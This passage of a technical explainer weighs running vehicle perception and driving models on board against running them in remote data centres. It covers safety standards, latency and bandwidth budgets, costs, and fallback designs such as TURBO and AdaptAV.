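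A fix for one situation may also fail. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again too early (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo deployed it.

None of these cases shows whether a larger model would have helped. The recall reports do not give model sizes or compare models, and several of the failures were at least partly failures of judgement. The case that best supports using a larger model may be the police roadblock Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. In California, a patrol car sometimes weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, and a Waymo car tried to drive past one. A large model trained on text as well as images might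 interpret this manoeuvre correctly without having seen it before. It might also interpret it correctly and still choose the wrong response, as the car in the flood did.

A system can fail in these ways and still have a good average record. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Most miles are ordinary, and a system can drive those very well while handling a closed lane worse than almost any human would.

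### What engineers have to show instead

Most of Waymo's remedies changed where its cars drive or how they respond to a hazard, as well as what they recognise. Car safety standards are similarly broad. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a failed chip. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. If a detector misses a person in snow, that usually falls under ISO 21448, because nothing has broken.

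ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they have good reason to think few remain. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, adds guidance on topics including training data, testing and monitoring after release. Developers have to argue that the whole system is safe for a stated use, and neither document sets an mAP above which a detector counts as safe.

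That use begins with an operating domain, the roads, speeds and weather in which the system may drive. A simple sum shows why restricting the domain can achieve more than a better model:

risk per mile = Σ (share of miles in scenario) × (dangerous failures per mile in that scenario)

Suppose a car fails dangerously once in 10 million miles in ordinary conditions and once in 1,000 miles in flooded areas, which make up 0.1% of its miles. In every million miles it drives, it would average about 0.1 failures in ordinary conditions and 1 in floods. Halving the failure rate in ordinary conditions would cut the total by less than 5%, while halving it in floods would cut the total by about 45%. Avoiding floods altogether would cut it by about 90%, but the operator would have to know where the floods are and give up some trips.

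Developers also need evidence on hazardous scenarios, and ordinary test sets are too small to supply it. If a system completes n independent trials without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, because a system with that failure rate would pass all n trials about 5% of the time. A perfect result on 496 images, the number in the snow test of the YOLOv8 detectors, would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in 165. Showing that failures occur less than once in a million trials takes about 3 million independent trials without a failure. Developers therefore look for dangerous scenarios on test tracks and in simulation instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. The reliability of the results depends on how accurate the simulation is and how well developers choose the scenarios.

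Because the search will miss some scenarios, the car also needs a way to detect problems while driving. It can check whether the camera and the lidar agree, whether objects vanish between frames, or whether an image looks unlike the training data. These monitors make mistakes too. At ten frames a second, a monitor with a false alarm on one frame in 1,000 would raise one every 100 seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would make false alarms rarer but delay the response to real problems.

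Finally, the car has to respond safely when its perception is uncertain. Slowing down is often a good start, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. As part of Waymo's remedy for construction zones, its updated cars slow down there even if they have not clearly identified what is ahead. But slowing down may not be enough, as in the case of the flooded road, and stopping in a freeway lane can itself cause a crash. The right response depends on the place, so developers have to work it out for each part of the operating domain.

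### How far does better perception lower the risk?

Better perception still makes a car safer if everything else stays the same. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If it starts braking 12 metres from a pedestrian, it hits them at about 25 km/h. If the detector finds the pedestrian half a second sooner, the car starts braking about 19 metres away and stops with about 3 metres to spare. Restricting where and when the car operates cannot rule out every unexpected pedestrian, so a detector that recognises people earlier, or in more unusual conditions, reduces a risk that the other safeguards leave.

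It is much less clear how much a given gain in accuracy reduces collisions. A larger detector changed the outcome in only one of the Berkeley group's three simulated crash scenarios, so the same gain may not always reduce collisions by the same amount. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests the link more directly by checking a detection score against collision rates in closed-loop simulation, where the car acts on what it detects and its actions change what happens next. The score builds on the rule in *USC* that a detector should not place objects farther away than they are. A carmaker could use the same kind of simulation to compare a small detector with a large one, keeping the planner and the scenarios fixed.

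A higher average can also hide new failures. In the snow test, the medium YOLOv8 found 9 more people in every 100 than the small one. It may have found 9 people the small one missed and lost none, or found 14 and lost 5 that the small one had found. An engineer should check for such losses before replacing the small detector, especially among people close to the car.

The number of dangerous failures also depends on how the operator responds to a better model. If a larger model halves the rate of dangerous failures per mile in snow and the company then drives twice as many miles in snow, the number of dangerous failures stays the same, though the extra trips may be worth having.

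## What can each location run within the time allowed?

A more accurate detection helps only if it reaches the planner while the car can still act on it. An on-board model meets its deadline if its run time is short enough. A remote model has less time to run, because the image has to reach the server and the answer has to come back:

transfer time + round trip + run time < deadline

Transfer time is the size of the input divided by the upload bandwidth. Round-trip time is how long a tiny message takes to reach the server and return. The answer is a few kilobytes of bounding boxes, so its size adds almost no time.

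*Managing Bandwidth* sets a deadline of 150 ms for object detection. Human drivers take 390 ms to 1.2 seconds to react, but after detecting an object the car still has to predict what others will do, plan and brake. Deadlines also vary with the situation. A car moving slowly through a crowded street can wait longer for a result than one swerving to avoid a crash on a motorway, as Schafhalter and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

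The table gives the 2024 paper's figures for four sizes of EfficientDet. The run times were measured on a Jetson Orin, which has the same chip as one of NVIDIA's computers for cars, and on an H100, a data-centre processor. The network times were calculated assuming an upload bandwidth of 200 megabits per second (Mbps) and a round trip of 12 ms, based on earlier 5G measurements.

| Detector | COCO mAP | Run time on the Orin | Run time on the H100 | Transfer and round trip | Remote total |
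|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 40.2 | 136 ms | 32 ms | 24 ms | 56 ms |
| D3 | 47.2 | 325 ms | 41 ms | 36 ms | 77 ms |
| D5 | 51.2 | 1,067 ms | 65 ms | 52 ms | 117 ms |
| D7 | 53.4 | 1,955 ms | 101 ms | 83 ms | 184 ms |

D1 is the only one of the four models the Orin can run in time. D5 meets the deadline with 33 ms to spare when run remotely, and it scores 11 points higher than D1. D7 is too slow in both locations.

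### How much bandwidth does the remote detector need?

The 117 ms total for D5 assumes that the image is compressed to about a fifth of its original size. The total includes 52 ms of network time, of which 12 ms is the round trip and 40 ms is uploading. At 200 Mbps, 8 megabits (Mb) can be uploaded in 40 ms. An uncompressed image of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels is 39.3 Mb and would take 197 ms to upload.

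The same paper gives the lowest bandwidth at which each remote detector meets the deadline, which is 19.0 Mbps for D3 and 43.6 Mbps for D5. These thresholds imply even smaller images, because D5 has 150 − 12 − 65 = 73 ms for the upload, and 43.6 Mbps delivers 3.2 Mb in that time.

| Size of the D5 input | Bandwidth needed for 150 ms |
|---|---|
| 39.3 Mb, uncompressed | 538 Mbps |
| 8 Mb, implied by the 117 ms total | 110 Mbps |
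| 3.2 Mb, implied by the paper's threshold | 44 Mbps |

Compression costs time and accuracy, so a remote D5 that receives heavily compressed images may not keep its whole 11-point lead.

Real networks can be much worse than those assumed in the table. *TURBO* (Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the Berkeley group's bandwidth study, reports measurements from a two-hour test drive with a 5G hotspot. Upload bandwidth ranged from 0.8 Mbps at the 5th percentile to 55.9 Mbps at the 95th, and round trips took from 60 ms to hundreds of milliseconds. With a 60 ms round trip, D5 has 25 ms left for the upload. Even at 55.9 Mbps, that is enough time to send only 1.4 Mb, less than half the smallest input in the table.

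The group suspected a problem with its antenna, and the nearest H100 it could reserve was 600 miles away. Based on earlier research, it expects 80 to 160 Mbps and round trips of 12 to 18 ms in a moving car. At 80 Mbps and 18 ms, D5 would need 183 ms with the 8 Mb image and 123 ms with the 3.2 Mb one, so strong compression can determine whether D5 finishes in time. In one trace from the test drive, a 19-kilobyte image took less than 6 ms to upload. Most of the delay then came from the 59 ms round trip, which compression can't shorten.

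The Orin's run times may also understate what on-board computers can do. Schafhalter and colleagues acknowledge that compilers, specialised software and compression could speed up the detectors, and EfficientDet is no longer an efficient choice. At 16-bit precision, the extra-large YOLO12 scores higher on COCO than D7, and Karimov and colleagues ran it in only 18 ms per image on a desktop graphics card. An Orin could be eight times slower than that card and still meet the 150 ms deadline. A carmaker should therefore compare the remote model with the best current detector its on-board computer can run, rather than with D1.

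A better detection that meets the deadline does not guarantee a better decision. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran detectors at higher resolution and found that when this changed a measure of driving error, the error increased 34–62% of the time.

### Late results describe an old scene

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 59 metres in the 1,955 ms that D7 needs on the Orin, so the boxes it returns show the scene as it was 59 metres earlier. The remote D7 takes 184 ms, in which the car travels 5.5 metres. Delay matters even more at racing speeds. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) gives the example of a 100 ms delay at 80 metres per second, which corresponds to 8 metres.

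A car measures its own movement, so it can correct most of that error for objects that stand still, but it cannot measure how other road users moved during the delay. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves about 2.9 metres in 1,955 ms, most of the width of a lane, but only 0.3 metres in 184 ms. Someone who steps out from behind a van during the delay is missing from the result. If the detector handles one image at a time, the planner also has to keep using each result until the next one is ready, by which time the result is twice as old as when it arrived.

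Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, built a score that counts delay as error. For every frame of a 30-frames-per-second driving video, they compared the detector's latest finished output with the objects' positions at that moment. The table gives average precision on this score, except in the first row, which gives ordinary average precision. All the detectors ran on a single GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

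| Detector and input | Time per image | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Task Cascade, full size, ordinary score | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, full size | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| RetinaNet, one-fifth size | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, half size | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, half size, with scheduling and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, three-quarter size, with scheduling and forecasting | 93 ms | 17.8 |

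A medium-speed detector did best, and the most accurate one did about as badly as the fastest. Scheduling sometimes makes the software wait a few milliseconds for a fresh frame instead of starting on one that is about to go out of date. Forecasting estimates each object's speed from its past positions and moves its box to where the object should be now. With forecasting, a slower and more accurate detector became the best choice. Faster hardware should favour even more accurate detectors, although the score reached only 20.3 when Li and colleagues simulated an unlimited number of graphics cards.

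A remote model could use forecasting in the same way, provided the car can determine how old each result is. Mobile networks make the delay vary from one image to the next, which is harder to handle than a fixed delay. According to *Bend the Clock* (2026), newer video detectors learn to predict future boxes directly, and one predicts boxes for several future moments to allow for different delays.

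### Driving models that generate their answer step by step

Detectors are small compared with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are driving models built on a language model. In *Can the Cloud Drive?* (July 2026), Parsa and colleagues calculated whether data centres could run VLA models and simpler ones for cars in New York City. They used an analytical model calibrated on processor specifications and some run-time measurements, and did not report any driving.

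The time allowed depends on how the car uses the remote model's result. If the result steers the car directly, the limit is 100 ms (the reactive budget), because the car makes ten decisions a second. The limit rises to 300 ms (the deliberative budget) if the remote model only refines a plan while an on-board model handles anything urgent.

For VLA models, the main obstacle is memory bandwidth, because the processor has to reread the parameters for every step of the reasoning and the planned path. For Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model with about 10 billion parameters, Parsa and colleagues calculate the decoding time as follows:

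- 16 steps of reasoning × 15.6 gigabytes (GB) = 250 GB
- 17 steps of path × 22.9 GB = 389 GB
- 639 GB ÷ 5,600 GB per second = 114 ms

The reading speed is Parsa and colleagues' estimate of what a B300, a 2025 data-centre processor, can sustain. Processing the images adds as much as 39 ms, and sensing, encoding and actuation add a little more. The total is 132 to 164 ms before any network delay, depending on how much of the model stays in the car. A faster network therefore cannot bring the total below 100 ms, but they project that faster memory will in 2027. They also project that remote VLA models will meet the reactive budget in busy 6G cells by about 2028. These dates depend on their assumptions about future processors and on 6G reaching its design targets. The 300 ms budget can already be met in many of their scenarios for 2026.

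Parsa and colleagues make clear that the 114 ms limit applies to one way of running one model. Storing the parameters with 8 bits instead of 16 would cut it to about 57 ms, and generating the whole path in parallel would leave only tens of milliseconds. NVIDIA's measurements in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) support the point about parallel generation. On a workstation graphics card, generating the path step by step took 222 ms, while a parallel method took 9 ms. Switching to the parallel method lowered the model's total run time from 312 to 99 ms.

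However, the 99 ms figure does not directly test the calculation. Each reasoning step took only 1.75 ms, and reading 15.6 GB in that time would require about 8,900 GB per second, more than even a B300's peak of 8,000. The model on the workstation card was therefore probably smaller, or read less data per step for some other reason. *FlashDrive* (2026) describes changes to the algorithm and software that cut Alpamayo 1's run time from 704 to 155 ms. The error of its single predicted path fell by 0.21 metres, but the error of the best of six predicted paths rose by 0.11 metres.

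Such large software improvements make the projected dates very uncertain. They also help on-board computers, which have less memory bandwidth, so faster decoding does not necessarily strengthen the case for a data centre.

### How many cars can one mobile cell serve?

Cars in the same area share the upload capacity of the nearest mobile mast. Parsa and colleagues estimate that sending compressed sensor data takes about 100 Mbps per car. If the car does the first stage of image processing itself, sending the resulting features takes 25 Mbps. If it runs most of the model itself, sending a short summary of the scene takes only 3 Mbps, but the car needs nearly as much on-board computing power as it would without a remote model.

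The table shows what each network generation could carry under their assumptions. The 5G row reflects existing capabilities, and the other two reflect targets.

| Network | Upload speed per user | Capacity of one cell | Cars per cell sending features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G | 10–50 Mbps | 250 Mbps | About 9 |
| 5G-Advanced | 50–200 Mbps | 700 Mbps | About 27 |
| 6G | Over 1,000 Mbps | 8,000 Mbps | Up to 320, before interference |

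New York has about 2.2 million registered vehicles and 10,000 cells. If a tenth of the vehicles used a remote model and 45% of those were on the road at once, the average cell would serve ten vehicles, slightly more than 5G can handle. The busiest cells may have three to five times the average load, or 30 to 50 vehicles, which would be too many for 5G-Advanced as well.

A network with enough average capacity can still miss a deadline. At ten images a second, 25 Mbps is 2.5 Mb per image, so a car uploading at that steady rate would need 100 ms for each one, which is the entire reactive budget. At the full speed of a 5G-Advanced cell, the same upload takes under 4 ms, but other cars have to wait their turn. The study therefore checks waiting time separately and allows one late result in 100,000, or about one every three hours of driving at ten decisions a second. With ten cars per cell, 5G-Advanced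 does not meet this standard for VLA models within the 100 ms budget in any year the study covers.

### What can current on-board chips run?

NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a newer chip than the Orin, does more arithmetic than many desktop graphics cards but reads its memory slowly. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) lists 273 GB per second for Thor and 1,792 for the RTX 5090, a desktop card that draws over four times the power. The data-centre B100 reaches about 8,000 GB per second, according to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026). Thor uses a low-power type of memory made for small devices, which saves power but is slower.

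Thor would take 2.3 seconds, at 273 GB per second, to read the 639 GB that Alpamayo reads in the July 2026 calculation. Storing the model is a much smaller problem. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts the model's memory needs at about 24 GB.

Robot models give a better idea of what Thor can do with software designed for it. In *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a test of robot models on edge hardware, X-VLA took 77 ms on Thor, π0.5 took 405 ms and FastWAM took 523 ms. Models can also be slow on data-centre hardware. *MindDrive* (2025) reports 540 ms on an A100 for a driving model whose language model has only 0.5 billion parameters, because image processing takes 400 ms of that.

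| Model | Hardware | Run time | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo, receiving features from the car | B300, data centre | 145 ms | Calculated |
| MindDrive | A100, data centre | 540 ms | Measured |
| Rover docking model | RTX 5090, desktop | 225 ms | Measured |
| Rover docking model | RTX 5090, desktop | At least 108 ms | Calculated |
| Rover docking model | Thor, on-board | At least 340 ms | Calculated |
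| π0.5 | Thor, on-board | 405 ms | Measured |

In the rover study, the measured time on the RTX 5090 is about twice the calculated minimum. If the same were true of Thor, it would need about 700 ms. The calculated 145 ms for Alpamayo on a B300 could also be too low, although Parsa and colleagues allow for the processor running below its peak speed.

Even software without a large model can be too slow. In a simulated drive, *ADPerf* (2025) measured an average of 128 ms for the lidar detection stage of Autoware, an open-source driving system, which dropped 6.8% of the lidar scans. The study also found that detection slows as the number of detected objects rises, so a busy junction is likely to take longer than an empty road. A system has to meet its deadline in the busiest scenes too, so its average run time is not enough to tell whether it is fast enough.

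### What would each location cost?

Parsa and colleagues assume that on-board hardware costs $400 a year per vehicle for a compact driving model, $1,000 for a vision-language model and $8,500 for a VLA model. The last figure is for a workstation-class graphics card in every car. A shared processor in a data centre starts at $10,000 a year but serves only cars that are driving.

A rough calculation from their inputs shows how much the result depends on how often people use their cars. At 145 ms per decision and ten decisions a second, each active car occupies 1.45 processors, which cost $14,500 a year. The car also still needs about 18% of its on-board computing power to produce the features, which costs about $1,600 a year.

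| Share of cars driving at once | Remote processors, per car | With remaining on-board hardware | Everything on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, private cars | $725 | $2,300 | $8,500 |
| 45%, mixed use | $6,500 | $8,100 | $8,500 |
| 65%, robotaxis | $9,400 | $11,000 | $8,500 |

These totals leave out network costs, buildings and spare capacity. Private cars also tend to be driven at the same hours, so the data centre would need more processors than a 5% average suggests. But newer processors are faster, and a data centre could serve several cars each time it reads the parameters. The pattern is more reliable than the amounts. Private cars gain most from sharing and robotaxis gain least, although robotaxis are the cars that drive themselves today.

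For the compact model, on-board hardware is so cheap that offloading saves little or nothing. Under the 300 ms budget, offloading VLA models also saves less than it appears to, because Parsa and colleagues leave out the cost of the on-board model needed for emergencies.

Mobile data can cost more than computing. *Managing Bandwidth* estimates a total of $3.88 per hour of driving, with $2.49 to rent an H100 and $1.39 for 50 Mbps of data at the 10th percentile of prices across countries. At the American consumer price in the same paper, the data would cost $16.88 per hour and the total would be $19.37. For someone who drives an hour a day, that is about $7,100 a year instead of $1,400. The paper calculates that a private car could use remote computing for 28 years before the cost reached $40,000, the price of an H100. At the American data price, it would reach that amount in less than six years.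 A carmaker would probably negotiate a lower price, and could limit its use of the remote model to difficult conditions.

### Planning may need smaller models than language does

A driving system has to see other road users and predict what they will do. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 prediction models at Waymo, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving. Each model receives the road layout, the traffic lights and five seconds of road users' positions and speeds, and predicts the next 11 seconds.

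Baniodeh and colleagues looked for the model size with the lowest error at each of seven training budgets. The best size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is the amount of computation used in training. Ten times the computation therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. For the same budget, the best language model would be about 50 times as large as the best forecasting model. The researchers suggest that driving relies less on stored knowledge and more on spatial reasoning than language does, and that most driving data show uneventful situations such as going straight.

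Models of this size suit an on-board computer. The largest would take up 236 MB at 16 bits per parameter. The part that generates the paths has four-sevenths of the parameters and runs in 22 steps, so it reads about 3 GB in total. Thor would take about 11 ms to read that much.

A developer can also use more computing power at run time without changing the model's size. Baniodeh and colleagues had three models generate between 8 and 1,024 samples, each a set of possible paths, then grouped these into six. More samples improved the predictions, and a small model with many samples could match a larger one with few. Beyond a certain point, the larger model achieved more with the same number of operations. The best size therefore depends on the computing power available in the car. Sampling may suit a chip like Thor particularly well, because the chip can read the parameters once for many samples,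 but the researchers counted operations and did not measure time.

The models receive objects that a perception system has already found, so the results do not show how large a pedestrian detector should be. The study also does not compare the models in unfamiliar weather or cities. In simulated driving, models trained with more computation had fewer failures, which included collisions and driving much more assertively or timidly than the human driver had. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* says developers can begin to "know with certainty" that better and larger data and models improve performance, but Baniodeh and colleagues warn that they tested too narrow a range of amounts of training computation to establish a law for driving performance.

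### Robots, phones and fixed cameras

A robot arm can often stop and wait for an answer, which a car on a motorway cannot do. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) uses an inference time of 150 ms for π0.5, or three of the robot's 50 ms steps. Meanwhile, the robot can hold its position or continue with actions from the previous answer. π0.5 produces 50 actions at once, enough for 2.5 seconds of movement, so even the 405 ms it needs on Thor leaves plenty of time to prepare the next batch. But those actions are based on an old image, so if someone reaches into the robot's path, a separate and faster safety system has to stop it.

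Drones can carry less hardware than cars, which makes remote computing attractive, but they also have to react quickly. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a drone model that runs on an Orin. It produces a steering action in 51 ms and a description of the scene in 150 to 165 ms, with the description running in the background at a lower rate. A remote model could take over the description more easily than the steering.

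A phone that sorts photographs has no strict deadline and could wait for Wi-Fi. Augmented reality has a tighter deadline, because labels have to stay attached to objects as the user moves the phone. Li and colleagues suggest that such applications may need to match human reaction time, which is about 200 ms for something a person sees.

Fixed cameras are usually the easiest case for a remote model. They can use a cable, and a 1 gigabit connection carries an uncompressed 59 Mb frame in 59 ms. Schafhalter and colleagues note that some systems for analysing video from fixed cameras aim for a low average delay over a long period. An occasional late frame therefore does little harm when the task is counting cars or customers. But a fixed camera that stops a machine when a hand comes too close needs every result on time.

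## How can a vehicle or robot use a remote model without depending on it?

Any mobile connection will sometimes fail, so a car that uses a remote model has to be able to drive without it. Most designs therefore keep a smaller model on board. They differ mainly in how soon they need the remote result, from a fraction of a second for object detection to hours or days for retraining the on-board model.

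### Racing against a deadline

The Berkeley group's first design runs both models at once. In 2023, Schafhalter and colleagues called this speculative execution, because the car sends each request without knowing whether the answer will come back in time. For each camera image, the software works as follows:

1. It decides whether to send the image and sets a deadline for the answer. If earlier messages are still queuing, it may send nothing.
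2. The on-board detector processes the same image.
3. If the remote answer arrives first, the planner gets it and the software discards the on-board one.
4. If the on-board detector finishes first, the software holds its answer and waits.
5. At the deadline, the planner gets the answer with the highest priority among those available. The software discards anything that arrives later.

Engineers set the priorities in advance, for example from each detector's accuracy on a test set.

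The wait in step 4 can delay the planner. The on-board detector, DETR-ResNet-50, takes 302 ms on an Orin. If the deadline is 500 ms and no remote answer arrives by then, the planner gets the on-board result 198 ms later than it would have without the remote model. At 22 metres per second (79 km/h), the car travels 4.4 metres in that time. A planner that could start with the on-board answer and revise it later would avoid most of this delay.

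On the group's drive through San Francisco, half of the messages got a reply within 68 ms and 90% within 336 ms, but 1% took more than 3 seconds. The larger DETR-ResNet-101 takes 118 ms on an A100 in a data centre, so at least 90% of its answers would have met a 500 ms deadline. Fewer than half would have met the 150 ms deadline that the group later set for object detection.

Schafhalter and colleagues used these network delays in their simulated crash scenarios. In the traffic jam, the car braked once it had detected the stopped motorcycle in three consecutive images. At higher speeds, such as 22 metres per second, the car could stop in time only if the remote detector responded quickly. But when the network was slow, a car using only the remote detector did worse than one using only the on-board detector, for example at 18 metres per second with a 3-second response. When the larger detector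 ran on board, it responded 222 ms later than the remote copy did over a typical connection, and the car hit the motorcycle.

In the red-light scenario, sharing positions prevented the crash, but this works only if both cars are connected. In the pedestrian scenario, the ready-made escape route let the car respond in 400 ms and swerve in time when the pedestrian stepped out 10 metres ahead. The on-board planner needed 500 ms, which was too slow. Once the car has downloaded such a plan, it can use it even if the connection fails.

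### Sharing a limited connection

A car with several cameras rarely has enough bandwidth to send every image. Suppose it has five cameras and a 100 Mbps connection, and a remote detector needs 40 Mbps for each camera to meet its deadline. Sharing the connection equally gives each camera 20 Mbps, so all five answers arrive late, whereas giving two cameras 40 Mbps each lets the car receive two answers on time.

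TURBO, the system that Schafhalter and colleagues described in 2025, makes this choice automatically. Engineers first measure the accuracy a of each model on each task, and the lowest bandwidth b at which it meets its deadline. While the car drives, the software solves this problem:

maximise Σ x × a, so that Σ x × b ≤ B

The sums run over all combinations of task and model. B is the available bandwidth, and x is 1 if a task uses a given model and 0 otherwise. Each task uses exactly one model. The on-board models have b = 0 and keep running as a fallback. The software can also choose how strongly to compress each image and whether to resize it in the car or in the data centre. It repeats the calculation every half second, and each calculation takes 14 ms on average.

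In simulations with recorded Waymo drives, TURBO raised average accuracy by up to 15.6 points over the on-board models. The average covered object detection on five cameras and one motion-prediction task. With 150 Mbps of bandwidth and a 20 ms round trip, the gain was up to 10 points.

Motion prediction needs the least bandwidth of these tasks to run remotely. Its input is 146 kilobits, about a hundredth of what the smallest remote detector needs before compression. The remote model scored 40 mAP against 22 for the on-board one, which raises the average over six tasks by about 3 points.

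The gain on a real road was smaller. During five minutes of good reception on the group's test drive, 88% of requests succeeded, and average accuracy over three cameras rose by 4.1 points. That gain was probably calculated from the share of timely answers and accuracies measured earlier on the Waymo images, rather than by comparing the detections with labels from the drive.

The left camera used a remote detector 86% of the time, the front camera 76%, and the right camera never. Schafhalter and colleagues explain that the right camera sees fewer cars, because Americans drive on the right, so a better detector adds less there on average. But that camera faces the nearest pavement, where a pedestrian might step into the road. TURBO lets engineers give important tasks more weight, although all tasks had equal weight in the tests.

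Accuracies measured in advance may also be wrong for the current conditions. In simulation, updating them every 20 frames added about 1 point to the median gain, but the updates used labelled images, which a car does not have while driving. Schafhalter and colleagues suggest using spare bandwidth to send occasional high-resolution images to the best model and comparing the other models' outputs with its output. They have not tested this, and it would work only as well as the best model does in those conditions.

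### A slow model that advises a fast one

Several recent robot systems split the work between a large, slow model and a small, fast one, which lets them use older answers from the large model. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026), a large vision-language model processes the scene and the task, and a small network turns its latest output into movements. The robot can therefore update its movements at the same rate however large the slow model is. The drawback is that the small network has to combine a current view with an older interpretation of the scene.

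The small network can be trained to work with delayed output from the large model. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a large model in a data centre and a light controller on the robot. During training, the controller learns to choose the current action from an old output of the large model and a new camera image. The robot still completed most tasks with delays of up to 40 control steps, which would be two seconds at 20 steps a second. The longest delay in training was half that.

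A slow model can also improve performance on longer tasks. In *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026), adding an agent that plans while the robot moves raised the success rate on a set of manipulation tasks from 25.2% to 43.9%. All the models ran on local hardware, so the result does not show whether the planner would work over a mobile network.

Old advice is more dangerous for a robot that travels. If a remote model tells it to turn left after 2 metres, but the command arrives when it has moved 1.5 metres, following the command literally would make it turn too late. *AsyncShield* (2026) warns that such outdated commands can put a mobile robot badly out of position and proposes on-board software to correct them.

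*Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) is more cautious. The data centre sends actions in advance, and the robot checks that its movements stay within a set distance of the predicted path. If they do not, the robot stops and holds still, a fallback that a car on a motorway could not use. With a simulated network delay of about 150 ms, the method reduced the time a robot arm spent waiting for the network by more than 60%.

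In the first two of these systems, the small network needs the large model's output to determine its actions, so it is not a full fallback. It can continue for a while with an old output, but after a long outage that output may no longer match the scene. A car with this design would still need a separate on-board system that could bring it to a safe stop.

### Retraining the on-board model afterwards

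*AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the car needs no remote answers while driving. The car detects objects with its own small model and uploads compressed video. In the data centre, a large detector labels the images, and the system retrains a copy of the small model on those labels. The car then downloads the retrained copy. A network outage delays the next update but does not affect driving.

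The large detector is a Faster R-CNN with 41 million parameters, and the small one is an SSD-MobileNet with 3.2 million. On Waymo images, the large one scored 52% mAP and the small one 23%. For detecting people, the scores were 45% and 17%. The large detector takes 130 ms per image on an Orin, and the small one takes about 5 ms. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the large detector is too big for the car, although it would meet the Berkeley group's 150 ms deadline if the Orin processed images from only one camera.

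To imitate a car in new surroundings, the small detector trained on Waymo images was retrained on BDD100K in four rounds of about 9,000 images each. Its average precision for cars rose from 0.6% to nearly 60%. The starting score is so low that a difference in image format or labelling may have contributed to it. The final score may be too high because all the images come from 200 videos, and any test images from the same videos as the training images would look much like them.

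Retraining on every frame takes longer and can lead to overfitting, because consecutive frames are similar. The best selection method kept the frames in which an object appeared or disappeared. Zhu and colleagues used the large detector's output to find these frames, since the small one might miss the object that makes a frame useful.

The method treats the large detector's answers as correct, so the small model also learns the large detector's mistakes. The large detector scored 52% on images like those it was trained on, and it may do worse in the unfamiliar conditions where the car most needs better labels. Engineers would also have to check that each update does not make the small model worse in familiar conditions.

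Retraining can be quick. In a trial with a small driverless shuttle, one round of ten passes through the data took about three minutes on an A100. But a carmaker would have to test each new version before using it in traffic, so retraining would not help the first car to meet an unusual hazard that day. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining images from many vehicles in future. Images from one car in a snowstorm could then improve the detectors in the others.

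### Is remote help always an improvement?

In 2023, Schafhalter and colleagues at Berkeley wrote that their fallback design ensures that using the cloud "strictly improves safety". The group's later TURBO paper calls remote models with a fallback "strictly better than using only local models", on the grounds that each task uses the most accurate model that meets its deadline, so accuracy can never fall below that of the on-board model.

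That holds for average accuracy on the test set, but not for every image. The illustrative on-board model labels 59.3% of unseen images correctly, and the remote model labels 74.5% correctly. This 15.2-point difference could arise in several ways.

| Illustrative case | On-board mistakes corrected | Correct on-board answers replaced by wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model also gets right everything the on-board one does | 15.2% of images | 0% |
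| Mistakes partly overlap | 22.2% | 7.0% |
| Mistakes are independent | 30.3% | 15.1% |

In the last two cases, a car that always gives the remote answer priority sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The on-board detector could also be more accurate on average in some conditions. For example, it may be better in snow if the carmaker trained it on snow and trained the remote one mostly on web images.

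The software could instead choose the more confident answer, but confidence is unreliable on unseen inputs. Or it could keep the boxes from both detectors, so the car brakes if either one finds a person. That would reduce misses but increase false alarms. If each detector caused one needless stop per 1,000 kilometres, never at the same time, the car would make two needless stops in that distance.

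Switching between models can cause trouble as well. Suppose only the remote model can detect a distant motorcycle, and the car brakes after detecting it in three consecutive images. If 90% of the remote answers arrive in time, independently of one another, there is a 73% chance that the first three all do. If 60% arrive in time, the chance is 22%. Later images may still give three detections in a row, but the car will be closer to the motorcycle by then. Software that tracks objects between images could keep the motorcycle in memory when one answer is late.

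The guarantee also holds only if the on-board model is as good as it would be without the remote one. But most of the savings that Parsa and colleagues calculated for private cars come from installing cheaper on-board hardware. A carmaker that does this has a weaker on-board model to fall back on, so its cars could be less safe during an outage than cars designed to drive without a remote model.

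### Sending only unusual images

A car could save bandwidth and money by sending only unusual images to the remote model, but something in the car must then recognise which images are unusual. If the small detector makes that decision, it may fail to send the images it handles worst, because it can be wrong with high confidence or miss an object without reporting any uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues warn that a filter on the camera could drop important frames for a long time, which would be a serious hazard in a car.

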